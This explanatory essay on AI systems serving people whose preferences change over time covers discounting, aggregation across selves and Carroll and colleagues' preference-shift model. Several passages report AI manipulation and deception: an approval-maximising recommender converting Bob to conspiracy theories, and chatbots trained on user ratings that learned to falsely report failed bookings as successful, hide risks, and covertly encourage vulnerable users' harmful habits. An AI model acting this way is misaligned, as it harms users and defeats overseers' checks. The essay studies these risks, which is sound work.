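Both discount like the walker, and both are naive. When Petra is deciding whether to join, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. Hugo likes having a membership. Buying one and going home is worth 1 to him, and exercising is worth −1. Each favours buying by one unit and then favours going home by one unit, so they would even make random slips equally often. But a helper that ignored discounting and added up the rewards would urge Petra to exercise and leave Hugo alone.

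Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Suppose a system observes someone who discounts the future in one way and must infer what would be best for them under another, such as exponential discounting. In nearly every environment, some reward functions fit the person's behaviour equally well but imply different best actions, even with unlimited data. The exception is when both ways of discounting treat a one-step delay alike, though the problem still arises in some environments. The proofs cover tasks with a limited number of steps and behaviour in a single environment.

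Asking Petra and Hugo to decide in advance whether to exercise could tell them apart. Petra would choose to exercise, because it is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to her at that point, and Hugo would choose not to. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) show in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that any degree of present bias can explain a record of someone's choices if it is paired with the right utility function. Economists can usually narrow down the possibilities by assuming that some circumstances affect only future rewards, but their estimates remain imprecise because the data mainly reveal the product of β and δ, and values of 0.9 and 0.8 give the same product as 0.8 and 0.9. Abbring and his co-authors therefore also recommend looking at whether people reverse their plans and whether they are willing to restrict their own options. *Identifying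 Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) likewise finds that the date on which someone completes a task doesn't reveal present bias without assumptions that are hard to justify.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate find that small errors in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour, including in the discount rate, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

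### Learning from someone who is changing

Petra's reward function stays the same throughout. Recent work also considers people whose choices change because they are still learning what they like, or because their preferences themselves change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. If the system knows only that the person's choices get close to the best ones on average, it can learn which option is best for them but not how much they like the others. Someone who settles on thrillers may like comedies almost as much or hate them. The system can learn more if it assumes that people keep choosing other options at rates that reflect how much they like them. Both results assume that the person had one fixed reward function all along.

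The problem is harder if the reward function can change, because it could be different at every moment. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the possibilities by looking for explanations with the fewest changes. This approach suits a person who changes careers once better than one who reverses the same plan every week.

Another approach is to let people correct the system. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if a user's preferences might switch at an unknown time, a system that never learns from feedback on its actions will make errors in proportion to the number of requests. A system that updates after its first error following each switch will make about one error per switch, or about three for a user whose preferences switch three times in a thousand requests. The proof assumes that requests are unambiguous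 and that each correction reveals what the user now wants. Such a system always follows the user's latest preference, so if the runner told it on Sunday to wake her and on Monday to leave her alone, it would obey both times.

### Adding up goals with different discount factors

A system that has learned everything a person wants may still be unable to represent those preferences with an ordinary reward function. Pitis (2023) shows this in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* with the example of a person, here called Leo, who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, because Leo cares about play mostly when it is immediate. A day of work gives a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits come later anyway. The value of a plan is the sum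 of its discounted rewards from play and work.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so Leo should play. Tomorrow's play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 today, and tomorrow's work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so he should plan to work tomorrow. Work is also worth more on every later day, so the best plan is to play once and then work forever. But if Leo or his AI system makes a new plan the next day, that day's play is again worth 0.5, so he plays again. He ends up playing every day, which has the lowest value in the table. Each goal uses exponential discounting and would cause no reversals by itself.

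A reward is "Markovian" if it depends only on the present state and action. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) gives a non-Markovian example, in which someone wants dessert after the main course. The reward for serving dessert depends on what the person has already eaten. Leo's best plan also depends on the past, because he should play only if he hasn't had his day of play yet. The days otherwise look the same to the system, so a Markovian reward function can't favor play on the first day and work on the second.

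Pitis proves that this problem isn't specific to Leo's numbers. His theorem concerns combining several goals, or several people's preferences, into one, and it makes these assumptions:

- Each goal, and the combination, satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for choices between gambles.
- Each goal, and the combination, is consistent over time, so today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's.
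- If every goal is indifferent between two courses of action, so is the combination.
- The method works for any set of goals, including ones with different discount factors, and every goal makes some difference.

No combination meets all these conditions if there are at least three genuinely different courses of action and the value of a future doesn't depend on the past. Harsanyi's theorem about groups implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values. If two futures differ only in how good they are for work, the combination must use work's discount factor of 0.9 per day. If they differ only in how good they are for play, it must use play's factor of 0.5, and a single discount factor can't be both. The problem disappears if all the goals have the same discount factor.

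This matters for systems that developers are already building. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) describes AI agents that have several goals, each with its own discount factor. Its method keeps a separate score for each goal, but anyone who added the scores into one Markovian reward would face the limitation in Pitis's theorem.

### Whose plan does the repair enforce?

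Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each day, the system multiplies the weight of each goal by that goal's discount factor. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9, so play is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, as Leo judged them the day before. He works, as planned. The system stores only one extra number per goal, far less than a full history. But the theorem fixes only the ratio between the weights. It doesn't determine how to compare the value of situations with different pasts, which Pitis regards as a question about values that mathematics can't answer.

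The larger problem is that the first day's self decides everything. By the eleventh day, the weight of work relative to play has grown by a factor of (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357. A day of play would have to be worth more than 107, instead of the usual 0.5, for the system to let Leo take the day off. Even if an old friend were visiting that day and he badly wanted to go out, the system would still apply the preferences he had on the day he switched it on. If he had switched it on a day later, it would have followed a different self's preferences. Pitis calls this a "first period dictatorship" and doesn't think people should have to live by it.

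The same thing happens when a system follows a hyperbolic discounter's original plan. Skalse and Abate call such behaviour "resolute" and show that it sometimes requires different actions in the same situation, depending on how much time has passed. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) presents a learning algorithm that takes elapsed time into account, and it outperformed an earlier method that did not. Tracking elapsed time makes the system better at carrying out a plan, but it gives no reason to favour the earlier self who made the plan over later selves.

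As a compromise, Pitis proposes "historical discounting". Each day, the system mixes the weights inherited from the past with the current self's weights. A number η between 0 and 1 sets the share of the inherited weights. In his test, the person's preference shifts over the first ten days from immediate play to an occasional day off.

| η | What the person does | Value to the first day's self |
|---|---|---|
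| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.9, the first self gets 97% of the value of its ideal plan, and later selves get their days off after about two weeks. This works because the first self hardly cares about the distant future. A person who cared as much about their life in thirty years as about tomorrow would have to give up more. Choosing η also means choosing how much authority past selves should have, and nothing in the person's behaviour determines that choice.

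Klassen and colleagues suggest another way to share control, for an AI assistant that books restaurants for a group of friends. They treat each friend at each stage as a separate individual and multiply these individuals' levels of satisfaction. If this rule were applied to two selves of one person, it would rank a life that gives each self a utility of 5 above one that gives them 9 and 1, because 25 is more than 9. Multiplying all of one self's utilities by ten wouldn't change the ranking, so the rule doesn't need a common unit. It does need a meaningful zero for each self, because adding a constant to one self's utilities could reverse the ranking.

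### Pooling feedback from different times

Developers who train a reward model on feedback usually leave out when each person gave it, so they combine a person's preferences from different times without choosing a rule for doing so. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean information that affects people's answers but doesn't reach the model, and they give the date of a comparison as one example. They prove that a standard reward model trained on such data ranks options by the Borda count, which is how often each option beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of options equally likely to come up.

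Suppose the runner is choosing how her phone should wake her, and she gives 60% of her feedback in the evening and 40% in the morning.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening (60%) | Loud alarm | No alarm | Quiet alarm |
| Morning (40%) | No alarm | Quiet alarm | Loud alarm |

If the phone offers only a loud alarm or none, the loud alarm wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. Adding a quiet alarm, which neither self ranks first, reverses the result. The loud alarm still wins 60% of its comparisons on average, but having no alarm now wins 70%, because it beats the loud alarm 40% of the time and the quiet one every time.

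The strength of the runner's preferences makes no difference to a reward model trained only on comparisons between these two options. Suppose she prefers a loud alarm to none by one unit in the evening, and none to a loud alarm by ten in the morning. If her two selves share a utility scale, averaging their utilities would favour no alarm by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units, but the reward model would still favour the loud alarm. Each self's weight is its share of the feedback, so she could change the outcome just by answering more questions in the morning. None of the philosophical views about how to weight past and present selves would support weighting them by their share of the feedback.

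Pooling also hides the disagreement. Someone who mildly preferred the loud alarm at all hours could get the same scores as the runner, who will object to it every morning.

Some methods avoid part of the problem by comparing only answers given close together. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) is designed for people who rate an AI system's behaviour in real time and whose standards drift. It compares ratings only within windows of about five seconds and ignores small differences. This prevents a harsh mood from being mistaken for dislike of what the system did at the time. But it trains a single reward model for each person on comparisons from all the windows, so if the person's ranking reverses between windows, the model pools the two rankings.

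Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. Developers can treat a wide range as a warning that something missing from the data affects people's answers. They tested this on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method detected the conflict without data on which raters had which instructions. They didn't test it on changes over time, and a wide range wouldn't show whether the cause was the hour, the season or a difference between people. Recording the time of each answer would let a model learn separate scores for the runner's evenings and mornings. Her phone would then need a rule for which scores to use when it sets the alarm.

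## What happens when the AI can change the preferences it serves?

An AI system that can change a person's preferences can score well by making the person easier to please. Suppose the runner's phone tries to maximise her approval over the coming year. It could stop setting loud alarms and praise her for resting until even her evening self lost interest in running. After that, all her selves would approve of what the phone did.

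The comparison with voting fails when the AI can change the preferences it serves. A voting rule can treat some voters unfairly, but it doesn't normally decide who the voters will be. The rule for combining the preferences of a person's selves determines what the AI does, which in turn helps determine which selves come to exist and have their preferences counted. Aneri also helped decide who she would become when she chose between police work and conservation work, but she at least made that choice herself.

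Carroll and colleagues describe how this could happen to Alice, who asked her AI assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than urging her to eat well. It would calm her down and order her burgers, and she would end up truly satisfied, though her earlier self, who had asked for help, might be horrified.

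### A model in which preferences can change

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a model called a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a probability of moving from each state to each other state after an action, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to what they call a Dynamic Reward MDP. The person is also in some "cognitive state", written θ, and each θ has its own reward function, which scores the AI's actions as the person would score them in that state. After each action a, both the world's state s and the person's state θ can change:

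$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods for learning rewards can't separate them. So θ may change just because the person has learned something or is hungry, even if their preferences haven't changed.

A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation. If one policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the system can follow it without choosing between selves. If no such policy exists, the setting is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide which reward functions count. A developer could treat θ as part of the world's state and write one reward function covering every case, but would still have to decide whose evaluation the function should represent.

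In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his usual self. Bob as he is now scores every exposure at −100, including any after he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob scores each one at +100 and always wants more. No policy is best for both, so the setting is normatively ambiguous.

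Suppose the system maximises the approval Bob gives at each moment, and that doing nothing scores 0 with Bob as he is now. Constant exposure scores −100 over one step, because Bob is still unconverted at the first exposure. The total rises to 0 over two steps, 100 over three and 800 over ten, so a system that looks more than two steps ahead will convert him.

Accepting this result means judging that the converted Bob's enjoyment outweighs the first Bob's objection. Carroll and colleagues argue that this judgment assumes the two Bobs' scores are on one scale and that adding them up over time makes sense. Changing the scores wouldn't settle the matter either. If the first Bob could increase his penalty to match the number of steps ahead, the converted Bob could increase his reward, and so on without end.

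Moment-by-moment approval can even override a preference that every self shares. In another example, the AI can do nothing or influence the person, with these scores:

| | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 5 | 0 |
| Changed self | 25 | 20 |

Both selves would prefer that the AI do nothing, and doing nothing for ten steps scores 50. But influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because the changed self gives everything a higher score. The changed self may be happier or may just use higher numbers, and the system would behave the same either way.

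### Eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might give such a system. They test these objectives on Bob and several other cases, including a poet and a news feed. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He doesn't pursue it on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he hates it. The news feed can offer ordinary news or clickbait. Users enjoy clickbait more at first, but it leaves them disillusioned with the feed and less satisfied later. The table shows the best policy under each objective for Bob before his conversion, Derek before he writes and a user who still trusts the feed.

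| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | News feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each self judges its own moment | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | The last self judges everything | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step | News |
| Initial | The first self judges everything | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
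| Natural-shift | The selves the person would have had without the AI | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Constrained | Each self judges its own moment, but the AI may not change how the selves develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | The current self judges only the next step | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Privileged | One chosen self judges everything | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
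| ParetoUD | Every possible self has a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

The real-time objective is appealing because it judges each moment by the preferences of the self living through it. It resembles the view that a preference counts only while a person holds it. Recommender systems come close to it when they add up clicks, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

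Judging everything by the final self seems wise if people's views improve with time. But this objective ignores every earlier objection, so it would convert Bob even if the system looked only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues think that reinforcement learning from human feedback can resemble it, because people judge a chatbot's response after reading it. Flattering them or hiding information from them may then pay off. (The comparisons with existing systems are rough, since the developers of those systems didn't say how to treat changing preferences.)

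An AI that serves Derek's initial self can still end up influencing him, even though changing his mind can't change the scores the system uses. His initial self values being a poet, so the system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, which turns him into someone who hates it. The unhappy poet scores each further step at −10, but the system would do the same if he scored it at −1,000, because his later scores never enter the calculation.

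The initial objective can also lock preferences in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers, it will convert him again. Asking him again later may not help, because the converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie initially approves of his unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot may encourage them, even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

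The natural-shift objective is meant to avoid lock-in by using the preferences the person would have developed without the AI. Those preferences may be no better than the ones the person would have developed with its help, and using them doesn't protect Derek. Without the AI he would have kept his ambition, so the system judges everything by the preferences of his ambitious self and pushes him into poetry. The constrained objective goes further and forbids the system to change the person's development at all. This protects both men, but it would also stop an educational assistant from making a student more curious than they would otherwise have been.

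The myopic objective limits the system to the next step, so it can't plan to change someone for later gain. It still chooses clickbait because the reward is immediate. Under the privileged objective, the developer picks one self as the authority, perhaps an idealised one with full information and time to reflect. The system may behave well if the developer picks well, but the formula doesn't help with that choice. Even the right choice doesn't ensure that the person remains the chosen self. If Derek's ambitious self is the authority, the system again turns him into someone else.

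ParetoUD (the "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability") is one of two objectives that Carroll and colleagues propose. A policy qualifies only if every self the person could become would find it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among these policies, the AI must choose one that can't be made better for any self without being made worse for another. Each self compares policies only by its own standards, so the selves' scores don't need a common scale.

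This still allows some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. As a cook, Taylor would prefer that the AI had encouraged cooking, and as a teacher, that it had encouraged teaching. But the current Taylor and both possible future selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so ParetoUD allows the system to encourage either career. In most of the examples, though, every action draws an objection from at least one self, and the system does nothing. A more persuasive system could create more selves, any of which might object, so it may be allowed to do less.

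### Long and short horizons

A system's horizon is how far ahead it looks when it adds up rewards. Designers might hope to prevent unwanted influence by choosing the right horizon. To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare how a person's reward functions develop with the system acting with how they would develop if it did nothing. A system has an incentive to influence the person if every optimal policy changes how those functions develop, even as a side effect.

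Their Theorem 1 concerns the real-time objective in a simple setting with finitely many situations, no randomness, and a person who has two possible reward functions. One action permanently switches the person from the first to the second. Suppose some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the switch than any policy could earn without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy makes the switch.

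The reason is that the cost of making the change is fixed, while the benefit continues. If changing someone costs C in total and gains g per step, the net gain after h steps is gh − C, which is positive once h is greater than C/g. A change that costs 1,000 and gains 1 per step pays off after 1,000 steps. The first self's objection can delay the change, but no finite objection can prevent it at every horizon. (The theorem doesn't directly cover Bob, who recovers if the system stops, but the arithmetic is similar.)

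The theorem doesn't imply that long horizons always lead to influence. If changing the person lowers the average reward, as clickbait does, a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. But a system that looks further ahead might discover how to make users addicted, which takes more than one step. A shorter horizon can make some kinds of influence impossible or unrewarding, but it can also keep the system from counting the reward that other kinds lose later.

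One example shows how hard it would be to find a safe horizon. Doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on.

| Horizon | Doing nothing | Influencing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 |
| 15 steps | 15 | 19 |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 |

Influence is advantageous only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who knew this could choose a horizon of 5 or 20 to remove the incentive, but another kind of influence in the same setting might be advantageous at those lengths.

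It can also be unclear how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site always shows the video that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. The system chooses one video at a time, but the session length it predicts depends on what users watch afterwards. If the site keeps retraining its prediction model on new data, and the predictions are accurate enough, its choices converge on those of a system that plans the whole session.

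### What the comparison establishes

Carroll and colleagues compare eight natural objectives and give examples where each goes wrong. The examples are small, and Carroll and colleagues chose the scores in them to be plausible, without measuring them in real people. They also don't prove that every possible objective fails, as Arrow's theorem does for rules that combine rankings, so a ninth objective might handle all the examples.

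Their strongest general argument compares Bob's case with another that has the same mathematical structure. Diana is scrolling on her couch, too tired to want a nudge from her AI personal trainer to exercise. A nudge would energise her, and she would then want the trainer to nudge her whenever she was tired. If converting Bob is wrong and nudging Diana is right, no formula that uses only the structure and the scores can give the right answer in both cases. But someone who thinks the trainer should respect Diana's wish to be left alone would not need to treat the cases differently.

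A fuller description might separate them, for example by recording that Bob's new beliefs are false. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that developers could record everything relevant in an open-ended setting such as social media. They also point out that their reward functions can't directly express a preference about how one's own preferences should change. The difficulty is in deciding how to score a whole history of events and preferences. Once a developer has decided, an ordinary reward function that takes the history into account can represent that decision.

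The model also assumes that the system knows all the person's possible reward functions and how they change, which real systems would have to learn. Carroll and colleagues argue that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the conflict remains even with perfect knowledge. A more practical difficulty is deciding what counts as "doing nothing", because four of their central ideas depend on it: influence, the natural-shift objective, the constrained objective and ParetoUD. In the news example they treat ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

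Carroll and colleagues are nevertheless "cautiously optimistic" that AI assistants could learn to make acceptable trade-offs when people's preferences change. People already help friends and relatives whose preferences change, usually in ways that others find acceptable, without a general theory. The hope is reasonable for assistants that behave like a thoughtful friend, but less so for assistants that try out strategies on millions of people and keep the ones that win the most approval.

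*Constructive Alignment* responds to this work. It objects that ParetoUD will probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations, and argues that AI systems can't avoid influencing people. It proposes letting a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change them. Among other limits, the system may not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind the person's preferences, and the person as they are at the end must broadly endorse what happened.

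It also sets an influence budget, which limits the total gap over time between someone's preferences with the AI and their preferences under some baseline. Suppose someone's interest in long books would stay at 60 out of 100 under the baseline, but a recommender system lowers it to 55, then 50, then 45. The gaps of 5, 10 and 15 add up to 30, so a budget of 25 would rule this out. A separate limit on the gap at any one time is meant to prevent rapid change. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an AI tutor, it could be the effect of a human tutor.

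These limits could handle the earlier examples better than any of the eight objectives. The ban on increasing factual errors would protect Bob, even though his converted self would endorse the conversion. The unhappy Derek would not endorse having become a poet. Diana's trainer could nudge her, since she would approve afterwards and believe nothing false. But this depends on how large the budget is, how much regret is acceptable and which baseline the developer picks. *Constructive Alignment* leaves these value judgments open, though its limits make them easier to see and adjust. It also concedes that a baseline of no intervention would be wrong for people whose existing preferences are shaped by addiction or violence.

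### Do AI systems change what people want?

Experimental evidence suggests that talking to an AI system changes whom people want to talk to next. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their choice. In the main analysis of 944 people, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

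Most of this gap seems to come from the human conversations. Beforehand, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group preferred an AI, so the AI group's preferences barely changed overall, while the human group's shifted a long way towards people. Still, participants who first wanted a human were more likely to want an AI next time if they had been assigned an AI.

A longer trial, run with OpenAI, found that participants' preferences shifted towards AI over 28 days. They talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the researchers randomly assigned them personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could say yes to both. Among the 981 people analysed, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and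 the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

| Topic of conversations | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show what would have happened without it. But the researchers assigned the topics at random, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that personal conversations caused the shift. It is weaker evidence about users in general, because the analysis left out most of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers also recorded only what people said they would choose, not whom they actually turned to.

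After the five-minute experiments, people who had wanted a human rated the AI's emotional support as highly as people who had wanted an AI had rated it beforehand. Their values may not have changed. They may have wanted good support all along and learned that a chatbot could provide more of it than they expected. In Carroll and colleagues' model this would still count as a new cognitive state, but it needn't involve any conflict between selves.

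Participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer an AI at the end. An increase of one standard deviation in validation was associated with about double the odds of this preference, after adjusting for their preference at the start. The researchers didn't vary validation at random, so people who were already warming to the chatbot may have talked in ways that drew more validation.

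Other studies find changes in how people feel about chatbots and about one another. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every group rated a chatbot as more useful, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves over successive sessions. The study doesn't establish whether the closeness led to the disclosures. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which includes a three-week study with 12 sessions, reports the effect described in its title. If a chatbot's flattery makes other people seem like harder work, it could make the chatbot more attractive by comparison.

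Even the wording of a question about what people want can change their answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers asked people to compare pairs of paths in a simple simulated task, and reworded the question to see if the answers would better fit a particular mathematical model of preference. In one experiment, the new wording significantly shifted the answers, but towards a different model from the one the researchers intended. Developers' usual tests would probably miss slower changes. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's goals can change over months, but most metrics and training methods for language models ignore this.

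### Does training on approval reward influence?

An AI system is more worrying if its training rewards it for changing people than if it changes them incidentally. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used automated tools to assess "disempowerment potential", the risk of leading users to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really theirs, or to actions that go against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

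In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowering the user received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores a chatbot's responses during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, but it sometimes gave the more disempowering response a higher score. These results suggest that training on approval could reinforce some harmful influence. But the data on users are observational, and people may approve of these conversations because they want someone else to decide for them.

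Users' approval is hardest to interpret when the AI has succeeded in influencing them. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or family, and many of these users regretted it at once. In about 50 other cases, users adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them. Most went on believing them, and those who did would probably have rated the system well, like the converted Bob. The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgments, but they could detect one only if the user recognised it in the same conversation.

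Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training on approval does. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot already trained to be safe, on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When users wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When a booking failed, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks, which made them more likely to do it and to give good ratings afterwards.

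The therapy conversations lasted only one reply, so the harmful behaviour in them didn't require long-term planning. This fits the argument that short horizons don't remove the incentive to influence people.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the simulated therapy users vulnerable, describing them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

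Simulated users are a weak guide to how often real people would reward such behaviour, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated users' ratings were unrealistic. But even if real people rarely reward manipulation, the 2% result suggests that a few users who do may be enough for the chatbot to learn it. The researchers also tried adding safety training throughout and using other language models to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Both helped in some settings, but safety training mostly improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests without removing much of the harmful behaviour, and with filtering the chatbot sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

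## Would better information and reflection remove the conflict?

Better information and reflection would remove some of the conflict between a person's selves, but probably not the part that comes from different basic values. They would remove all of it only if the selves disagreed solely because of ignorance or confusion. In that case, the selves' idealised preferences would agree, and nobody would have to weigh one self against another. A developer could then serve every self by giving all the authority to one idealised self, which is one of the options that Carroll and colleagues compare.

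The hope that better information and reflection would remove the conflict fits some cases well. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. If he finds out next week, he will no longer want to take it to the park, but his present and future selves differ only in what they know. The woman who wanted to report from war zones at twenty and to live in a small town at forty-five is a harder case, because nothing she learned in between would have changed her mind at twenty. The hope is that further knowledge, or better thinking, would have.

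### One person's extrapolated volition

The best-known plan for building AI on idealised preferences is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) proposed as the first goal of a superintelligent AI that would act for all of humanity. Roughly, the AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

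Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him. In a second example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, when in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of what Fred really wants. This goes further than the diamond case because it puts one of Fred's wishes ahead of another.

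Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong when predicting what an improved Fred would want:

- **Spread.** The prediction could come out several ways.
- **Muddle.** The person contradicts themselves, like someone who wouldn't want a banana if they got one and would complain if they didn't. Nadia, who would wish she were single if she married and married if she stayed single, is muddled in this sense.
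- **Distance.** The person as they are now would find the result hard to understand or accept.

Where the predictions diverge, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the uncertainty and self-contradiction are too great, it should ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He thinks that is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

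These rules are sensible for the woman of twenty, up to a point. If she could reflect well and end up wanting either life, an AI assistant shouldn't steer her towards one, and it should warn her before she closes off the other. But some choices can't wait. Aneri's place on the police training programme will go to somebody else if she waits, and Fernando has to give his pension scheme an answer now. Putting off either decision would mean choosing to let the option lapse.

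Yudkowsky regarded these rules as provisional. In the same essay he called his text obsolete and moved the rules about agreement out of the AI's initial design. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, still has the AI act only to the extent that most people, once idealised, would want the same things.

He also argued against starting from each individual's volition separately, because any mistake in the rules for how individuals interact would then be permanent. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* still outlines a version for one person. It describes many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development. Some of them form a parliament, where they vote and trade. A parliament is needed only if its members still disagree, so this proposal does not rely on idealisation to end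 the conflict. In the discussion of the proposal, one reader asked why a parliament should settle comparisons within a person when people don't accept it as the solution to comparisons between persons.

### Values as estimates of a real quantity

A stronger reason to expect agreement would be that there is something to agree about. Pettigrew examines this view under the name One True Utility Solution. On this view, outcomes have an objective value, and a person's utilities are their best estimates of it. If V₁, V₂ and so on are the possible true utility functions, a person's own utility for an outcome x is

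$$U(x) = \sum_i P(V_i)\,V_i(x)$$

where P(Vᵢ) is how likely they think it is that Vᵢ is the true one. A change in someone's values is then really a change in their beliefs, and a disagreement between two selves is a disagreement about the evidence.

In Pettigrew's example, Effie is 20 and thinking of joining the army. She thinks that a soldier's life is objectively worth either 9 or 1, with equal probability, and that a civilian's life is worth 5. She knows that by 30 she will have come to either admire soldiering or disapprove of it, but she can't tell which.

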